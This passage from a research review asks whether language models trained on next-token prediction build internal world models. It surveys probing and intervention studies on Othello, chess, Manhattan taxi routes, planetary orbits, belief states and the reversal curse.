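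Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the score depended heavily on using a sample of only 1,024 pictures. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbours for a picture because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to others about the same make. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap between two models of the same kind of data persisted as the collection grew. The upward trend also did not continue with newer and stronger language models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

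Other methods have found closer matches. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports an experiment that rotated vectors from a text-only model into the internal space of an image classifier trained without text. Each vector makes the text model more likely to produce a particular word. In the classifier, the vector for an object raised the score for that object's class above almost all the others. This is stronger evidence than similar distances, because the vector changed the classifier's output in the corresponding way.

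*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies networks that learn from pairs of observations of the same scene by predicting one observation's internal representation from the other's. It proves that such networks reach the same representation from text as from images, up to a rotation. The proof requires both observations in a pair to come from the same scene, and raw web text is not sorted into such pairs. Training on good pairs needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same alignment with image models. On this evidence, text contains much of the shared structure, but next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn it.

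### Reference and understanding

If researchers calculate a rotation from matched words and pictures, those matches supply the link to the world that the text lacked. But the structure of text can narrow down what words refer to even without matches. Balestriero and LeCun report results on a benchmark that requires matching pictures to 100 object names with no paired examples. With language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the right name was among the top five guesses at most 56% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Their own text model reached 64%. Koepke and colleagues caution that this kind of matching has worked only on restricted sets of categories and does not scale to realistic data.

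The benchmark resembles another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagined training a model on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, then asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping. They considered this test patently unfair because, in their view, English text alone contains no information about what its words refer to. Naming the object in a picture is much easier than counting jumping dogs, but a score of 56% shows that text does contain some of this information.

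A model's words might refer to things even without such a match, according to the causal theory of reference associated with Saul Kripke. On this theory, a name refers through a chain of use that leads back to its bearer. Someone who has only read about Aristotle can still refer to him, even if much of what they believe about him is wrong. If such a chain can pass through a training corpus, "Aristotle" in GPT-3's output refers to Aristotle. However, Kripke's account requires each new speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did, and it is unclear whether a base model has intentions.

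Whether any of this is understanding depends partly on the kind of meaning involved. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an expression's stable meaning from what a speaker intends by it on a given occasion. "It's cold in here" has the same stable meaning whether the speaker is complaining or asking someone to close a window. For Bender and Koller, understanding requires recovering the speaker's intention. The 2021 proofs about code require only representations that preserve relations such as equality, so a program could meet that standard for arithmetic without recovering anyone's intentions.

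Experiments on colours and pictures can't show which standard is right. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) considered the philosophical arguments in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and found no definitive reason to think that models of this kind could never understand language, though they did not think it obvious that such models could.

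## What have researchers found inside networks trained only to predict?

Researchers can test directly whether a network has a world model in the representational sense, because they can record every number the network computes, though it is hard to work out what those numbers represent. The clearest results come from small networks trained on games and artificial sequences, where researchers know the exact state of the game or process that produced the data.

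### How a probe works

After each layer, a transformer has a vector for every position in its input. A probe uses one of these vectors to predict some property of what the input describes. Suppose the input is a list of moves in a board game and each vector holds 512 numbers. A linear probe for one square has 512 weights for each thing that could be on the square. For each option, it multiplies the numbers by that option's weights and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers train these weights on games where they know what is on the square, without changing the network, and then test the probe on other games.

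A probe's high score alone proves little about what a network has learned or uses. Even a network with random weights passes on much of its input, and a probe may be able to work out the answer from that. A probe with several layers can also do calculations that the network never does. And the information may be in the network's vectors without affecting its output.

Researchers deal with the first two problems by probing an untrained network for comparison and by keeping the probe simple. To find out whether the network uses the information, they alter the vector until the probe gives a different answer, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes to match. If the network doesn't use what the probe picked up, the edit should not produce the right new output.

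### A network trained on Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did all of this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

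Researchers trained an 8-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, such as "C4". Nothing in the data indicated that there was a board, that some squares were next to each other, or that discs changed colour. After training, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

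To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a second one without any games that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second network still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rate at the best layer. For comparison, calling every square empty would be wrong about 47% of the time.

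| | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Two-layer probe | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The comparison with an untrained network is necessary because a probe could get almost three-quarters of the squares right even when the network had learned nothing. The two-layer probe did far better on the trained network, so its accuracy there came partly from what the network had learned.

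To intervene, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the network's vector by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. Later layers partly undid the change because they also used information about the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit in each later layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

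The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have handled these boards by memorising similar games, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from an internal representation of the board.

The linear probe's failure left some doubt, because the two-layer probe might have done part of the calculation itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the linear probe's labels. They trained it to classify discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as "black" or "white". Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

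Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so finding a disc's colour means combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A weighted sum of the two cannot give the colour, because a change of turn reverses which colour "mine" refers to. The network's scheme suits its task because the rule for a legal move, stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", is the same for both players.

This also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.02 when they erased a disc.

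However, the board does not explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They found that the models learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

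### Chess games played by people

Random games are unlike most text, which people write for a purpose. Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on a network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few of those games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many. The networks predicted game records like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time.

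The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. None of 100 sampled games it played matched a game in the training data after ten turns. A linear probe identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square, without changing the text of the game. After the edit, 92% of the network's next moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% when he made no edit. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct, so the vectors do not act independently.

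The moves in human games also depend on a hidden cause, the players' skill. A linear probe on the trained network could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen calculated a "skill vector" from the difference between the network's activity in strong and weak games, and used it to change how well the network played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. In normal games, subtracting the vector cut the network's win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the rate only to 72.3%. But in games that started with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

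Karvonen suggests that random openings look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts weak moves after them. This fits nost's argument that a good predictor should continue a weak student's homework with wrong answers. A network can therefore contain knowledge that its predictions don't fully reveal.

### The state of a running program

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself. The text never showed the grid while the program was running. After training on 500,000 programs, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

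Researchers then trained probes to read, after each command, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe scored 63.2% on average and a two-layer probe 82.3%. One objection is that the network might store only the list of commands while the probe learns to run them.

Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant. In one version, "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They worked out the robot's states under the new rules and trained new probes to read them from the network's original activity. If the activity held only a list of commands, the new rules should have been about as easy for a probe to learn as the real ones. Instead, the linear probe's score fell to 53.1% and the two-layer probe's to 76.1%.

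The network therefore represented something about what the commands do. The smaller drop for the two-layer probe suggests that a more powerful probe computes more of the answer itself. Jin and Rinard have only indirect evidence that the network used this information. They found that the probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose together during training, but they did not edit the network's representation of the robot's position to see whether the program changed.

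Bender and Koller hold that tests in code help only a learner equipped to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's result bears on this view because their network was not equipped to do so.

### Maps and dates from ordinary text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama-2 models encode the locations of places. They gave the base models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the internal vector at the last token of each name. They then used a linear probe to estimate latitude and longitude from these vectors. They did the same for the years in which historical figures died and for the dates of artworks and news headlines.

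They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's estimates account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. For the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the results on names the probe had not been trained on were:

| What the probe estimated | R² |
|---|---|
| Position of places around the world | 0.91 |
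| Position of places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Year of a historical figure's death | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.89 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.75 |

Two-layer probes did little better. The maps were much less accurate in the Pythia models, a set of smaller networks trained on 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3. Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the difference in training data explains much of the gap.

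The probe might still have supplied the map itself. If the network represents only which country each place is in, the probe could learn one latitude and longitude for each country and place every town at its country's centre. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They then measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to a town's true position than it put the town itself. Chance would be 50%. For the largest model, the share was 7% when the town's country was in the training set and 16% when it was not. Within New York City, leaving out a whole borough raised the share from 26% to 43%, which is close to chance.

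The probe usually placed a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model itself represents position. They note that the model could instead have a set of overlapping regions that don't follow national borders.

A model may contain a map that has no effect on what it writes. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this, and they tested whether the smallest Llama-2 model uses its information about dates by fixing the value of a single neuron that tracked release dates. The model had to complete a sentence stating that a named song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the neuron's value changed the decade the model predicted. The model therefore uses information about dates in one kind of sentence, but the test doesn't show that it would use a map to plan a route. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that these representations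 belong to a fuller model of the world.

### Tracking the beliefs of an ideal observer

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but text usually leaves its hidden causes uncertain, as in the two-coin example, where the best predictor kept a probability for each coin. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether networks represent such probabilities.

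Their data came from hidden Markov models. A process of this kind is always in one of several hidden states, and at each step it produces a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each state is. These probabilities together are the observer's belief state. After each token, the observer updates them by

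new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × p(token, j | i)

where the last factor is the probability that a process in state i produces that token and moves to state j. The symbol ∝ means that the observer then scales the results to add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, then a 1, then either digit with equal probability. The hidden state is the process's position in the cycle. Before the first token, each of the three states has a probability of 1/3.

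Suppose the first token is 0. The process had a 1/3 chance of starting at its fixed 0, which always produces a 0, so this case has a weight of 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. It also had a 1/3 chance of starting at its random digit, which produces a 0 half the time, so this case has a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. It can't have started at its fixed 1. The first case is twice as likely as the second, so there is a 2/3 probability that the fixed 1 comes next and a 1/3 probability that the cycle restarts with its fixed 0.

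If the second token is 1, the second possibility is ruled out. The process must have just produced its fixed 1, so a random digit comes next. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
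| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best forecast of the next token is the same after "0, 1" as after "1, 0", but the beliefs are different, and they can lead to different forecasts one step later. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the token after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With the two coins, the next-token forecast was enough to calculate the belief, but here it isn't.

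Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. In this process only seven points ever occur. Shai and colleagues also used a process in which the observer never becomes certain. Its possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on tokens from that process and fitted a linear map from its 64-number vectors to the triangle. The mapped vectors formed the fractal, which became sharper as training went on. When they randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the same method produced only a blob in the middle of the triangle.

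In the fractal process, the next-token forecast determines the belief, so the network might have represented only the forecast. An experiment with another process ruled this out. That process produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between forecasts much less well (0.31). The full pattern was present in all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer.

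This also explains the Othello result. The position on the board determines which moves can follow, so an ideal observer's belief about an Othello game is just the board position. But Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs inside their networks, so they showed only that the information was there. They also cite a hand-built network that predicts the third process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the linear representation that training produced.

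### Why learn something the next token doesn't need?

Next-token training can preserve a distinction that makes no difference to the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to how transformers are trained. Training lowers the loss over the whole text, so an error at one position can affect what the network learns to compute at another.

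Some features help predict the very next token, and the loss on that token trains them directly. But self-attention lets later positions use the vectors of earlier ones, so an error at the 50th token can change what the network learns to store at the 20th. The researchers call this pre-caching. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so it may carry out a calculation at the 20th token only because it is useful at the 50th, which they call circuit sharing.

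Rofin and colleagues tested the role of pre-caching by training networks in which errors at later positions could not influence earlier vectors. These networks could not learn an artificial task that required noting which tokens came after an "A" and using this information later. On simple children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so a network needs pre-caching to predict stories well. Probes could still read parts of speech about as well as before, so a network can learn basic grammar from immediate predictions alone.

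The network's representation of the Othello board is uneven for the same reason. Probes were less accurate on squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues tracked the adjustments during training and found that the network's representation of these squares came from pre-caching and circuit sharing, with no measurable contribution from immediate predictions. A network trained this way is less reliable at learning the parts of the world that don't affect its next prediction.

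In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared training a network to predict one token at a time with training it to predict several at once, using routes through random road networks. They looked at pairs of routes whose next steps differed but which would reach the same place one step later. Training on one token at a time made the network's vectors for these routes only 0.03 more similar than those for random pairs, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Training on two tokens at once raised the difference to 0.21.

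But it also created false connections. A very simple model trained on the routes A–C–E and B–D–E strengthened a link from A to D because both C and D lead to E, even though neither route contained that link. Zhong and colleagues had to add further training targets to reduce these false connections.

### Larger models and ordinary text

Large language models can track hidden processes they first encounter in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models (roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters) 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them invented for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could recover an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99,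 depending on the model and the process.

They then replaced the belief in the model's vectors at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence. The predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not produce the right predictions. The effect was strongest when they edited the last third of the layers. This goes further than Shai and colleagues' experiment because it tests whether the model uses the belief, as well as whether the belief is present.

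The high R² values overstate the result somewhat. Probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter was independent of the others, presumably because the vectors contain information about the last few letters and beliefs depend partly on those. For most of the processes, the models' activity did contain more than information about recent letters. Balcells and colleagues had also picked processes that the models predicted well. They could not establish whether the extra information in a belief affects predictions beyond the next token.

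Whether a model uses what it represents can also depend on the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as having a world model only if its representations of the world affect its predictions, and finds that a few worked examples in the prompt can make them do so.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody can list the hidden states behind it. Shai and colleagues point out that the set of possible beliefs would also have far more dimensions than a network's vectors, so a network could represent them only in compressed form. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got around the first problem by adding a hidden state to text. A language model wrote ordinary-looking documents while the experimenter pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, ordered in a ring. About every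 20 tokens, the direction changed to one of its two neighbours.

A small network trained only on these documents partly tracked the active direction. A linear probe matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the right direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. Much of this came from recognising the wording that each direction produced. A second network, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the difference to the first network having learned the order of the ring.

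Researchers have found much less when searching for such structures without planting them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in the activity of a pretrained language model. A group of features can form such a shape without representing probabilities, so the study also tested whether each candidate helped predict the text and whether editing it had the expected effect. Only one candidate passed both tests.

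The small-scale experiments show that next-token training can produce internal variables that track a hidden state and that the network uses, but not how much of the world a model like GPT-3 represents in this way. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) calls the evidence inconsistent across domains. It contrasts networks trained on Othello with networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits, which predicted well without learning the true map or the laws of motion. It also cites a 2023 test by Kim and Schuster in which models had to keep track of objects in boxes. Models trained only on text, up to GPT-3's size, failed completely, and the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had been trained heavily on code. The 2026 study finds that models with fewer than a billion parameters can keep track of things in natural stories, so the earlier models probably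 didn't fail because they were too small.

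## Can a network predict well and still have a wrong model?

A network can predict almost every token correctly and still have a badly wrong model of what the text describes. In the clearest case, networks gave good directions around Manhattan, but the street map their directions implied was physically impossible.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token of short texts describing taxi rides in Manhattan. Each text contained a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers built the texts from the pick-up and drop-off points of real rides and a map with 4,580 intersections, but did not give the transformers the map.

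One set of texts used the shortest route for each ride. A second used routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third used random walks through the streets. On new trips, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. The turn it ranked most likely was almost always legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its internal activity in 91% of cases. Similar evidence had suggested that the Othello network represented the board internally.

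The researchers then drew the map that each network's routes implied, keeping the real intersections and using real streets wherever a route allowed it. The map from the network trained on random walks still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers corrupted turns in correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

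They also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another random legal turn. The destination always remained reachable.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes after training on shortest routes | Valid routes after training on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
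| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The collapse in the middle column partly reflects the training data. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the loss does not constrain what a network predicts after one. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes might fail after a detour. Someone with a street map would still find a route, so detours are a good test of whether the network has a map.

### A stricter test of coherence

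A network that allowed exactly the legal tokens in every situation would have recovered the rules completely. But a network can be nearly right about the next token without having nearly the right rules. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

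A stricter test is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The theorem implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test has to look beyond the next token.

A network with a correct model should allow the same continuations after any histories that lead to the same state. For example, "east, north" and "north, east" may lead around a block to the same corner, where a driver heading for a given destination has the same options either way. The network should also allow different continuations after histories that lead to different states. If only one of two corners has a street going west, the network should allow "west" at that corner and not at the other. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each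 of its tokens a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Same state treated alike | Real differences detected | Detected differences that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The last two columns somewhat penalise networks trained on shortest routes for giving a low probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way, as they should. The first column doesn't have this problem, because the best way onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the driver got there. The network trained on shortest routes still met the first column's requirement only 10% of the time.

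More varied data helped. The random walks also provided far more text than the shortest routes (4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million), and the network trained on them was larger. But an equally large network trained on the second set, which had 1.7 billion tokens, did no better than the one trained on the shortest routes. This suggests that variety mattered more than quantity. Even with random walks, the network treated the same state differently half the time.

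The results for Othello were similar. A network trained on artificial games did well on both requirements, while one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. The researchers also gave large language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time.

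### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

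Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then measured its inductive bias, which is how a learner generalises when its data fit several answers. Someone who sees 2, 4 and 6 will probably guess that 8 comes next, although other rules fit equally well, and the guess shows what kind of rule they expect. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions of new quantities should depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities.

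To test whether the network relied on an orbit's Newtonian state, researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of that state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. If the copies had relied on the state, they would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

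The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

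A network can score poorly for inductive bias and still have learned something useful. On this measure, a transformer pretrained on Othello moves did no better than an untrained one. But pretraining raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% when the researchers fine-tuned it to judge which player had more discs. When it made errors, it tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that next-token training gives weaker support to features that the next prediction doesn't need.

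Part of the failure with orbits came from how the researchers had encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear map from the trained network's token vectors recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In these vectors, a circular orbit became a set of blurred clusters. A network that represents space this poorly will have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces.

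Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training, so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

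The network with 100 positions had learned Kepler's description, which is correct, and it predicted orbits better than the network with two. So low prediction error doesn't by itself favour the deeper law. The researchers got the network to learn the force by restricting it to two positions, which they knew to be enough under Newton's laws. Their task was easier than the original because gravity had the same strength in every orbit, so the network did not have to infer any masses. They used probes to look for the force and did not repeat the fine-tuning test.

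### Facts learned in one direction

Other failures come from the order in which text presents information. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but never when they put the name first. After name-first training, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same dataset.

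"The Reversal Curse" suggests why a model trained on "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A". Training makes B more likely after A, and may do so by adding information about B to the network's representation of A. This adjustment depends only on predicting B from A, so it gives the network no reason to add information about A to its representation of B, which it would need to answer the reverse question. The model can easily reverse "A is B" when the statement is in the prompt, so the problem is in how the weights store facts, not in the model's ability to reason about identity.

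GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when asked. Web pages probably mention the celebrity before the parent much more often than the reverse. Meta's Llama-1 base models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, even though they lacked the later training that might have made GPT-4 avoid discussing private individuals.

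Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse would remain even after training on the whole internet, because most facts come up only rarely. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation.

Changing the training objective or the mix of training examples can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) kept ordinary next-token training and changed only the mix of examples. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 50% on reversal tasks, and the paper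 attributes the remaining gap to a shortcut that was hard to remove.

### Answers that require planning ahead

A different failure comes from teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens during training. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's route-finding task, suppose the roads are 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2, and the network has to list the stops from 7 to 2. The answer is 7, 5, 2. Only the choice of 5 requires planning, because by the time the network has to predict the 2, it has already been given the 5 and only needs to look up the road that starts there.

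The loss on that one token is a poor training signal because the network has to trace the whole route back to choose correctly, and one wrong step makes the result no better than a guess. If a route had five steps, with ten possible operations at each, the network would have to find one combination among 100,000, and a nearly correct combination would not lower the loss.

Networks that fitted 200,000 training maps perfectly still chose the first road at random on new maps. With five roads, they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first stop, the networks almost always followed that road to its end, even when it led to the wrong place. But when the researchers reversed the answers, so that the networks listed the stops from the destination back, even networks trained from scratch learned the task. So the networks were capable of finding the route, but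 training on the forward order did not teach them to.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but have not tested, that something similar happens with stories. An author may plan a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, while a network trained on the finished text might learn to write the resolution without learning to plan it.

### Predicting several tokens at once

One possible remedy is to make the network predict several tokens without seeing the correct ones in between. Bachmann and Nagarajan did this by replacing the earlier stops with placeholders. In most settings, the networks could not learn even the training examples. On some easier maps they did learn the task, and they learned the later stops first, which suggests they were working backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently.

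In April 2026, Zhong and colleagues tried a gentler version on the Manhattan routes. Their network still predicted the next token in the usual way, but extra layers also predicted later ones during training. The researchers then discarded these layers. In another version, they added further targets that pulled the extra layers' internal vectors towards those the network produced after processing the real intermediate tokens. This was meant to reduce the false connections that multi-token training had created in their simpler experiments. All these networks trained on shortest routes:

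| Training | Same state treated alike | Detected differences that were real | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 10.8% | 35.7% | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 11.4% | 29.3% | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens and further targets | 14.3% | 28.5% | 73.3% |

Multi-token training barely helped on this test. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of a little over one percentage point, so the first small gain in coherence could be due to chance. The training also made the networks worse at telling different states apart. Random walks had helped much more, with 50% in the first column and 99% in the last.

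### Leaving out the steps in between

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (September 2026), Detkov and Thomson tested another way of making networks combine information. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that move from one state to another and obey a rule. For example, "left" and "right" might always undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 1 to state 2, "right" must lead from 2 back to 1. They withheld 5% of the moves, choosing ones that a learner could work out from the rule and the remaining moves.

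Two training methods used the same two-step paths. In next-state training, the network received the state reached after the first action before it predicted the state after the second. In compositional training, it received only the starting state and the actions, so it had to work out the intermediate state itself.

Next-state training never got above chance on the withheld moves unless the two actions were identical. Compositional training averaged 96% accuracy for three kinds of rule: that actions undo each other, that their order doesn't matter, or that two actions in a row equal a third. It failed completely on rules such as "four left turns bring you back to where you started". Its accuracy also fell as the chain of inference got longer, from 95% for moves that followed directly from the training data to 49% for those that required one inferred move first, and 15% for the next level.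 Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%.

The same idea helped language models learn facts about 512 people. Detkov and Thomson used ordinary next-token prediction to fine-tune base models with up to 4 billion parameters, either on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" or on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". After training on the first kind, the models could infer about 1% of the withheld facts. The second kind raised this to 73% for grandparents and 45% for predecessors and successors. Neither kind helped the models infer children from parents, possibly because a parent can have several children. In an artificial family tree, giving each parent a 10% chance of a second child cut accuracy from 99% to 63%.

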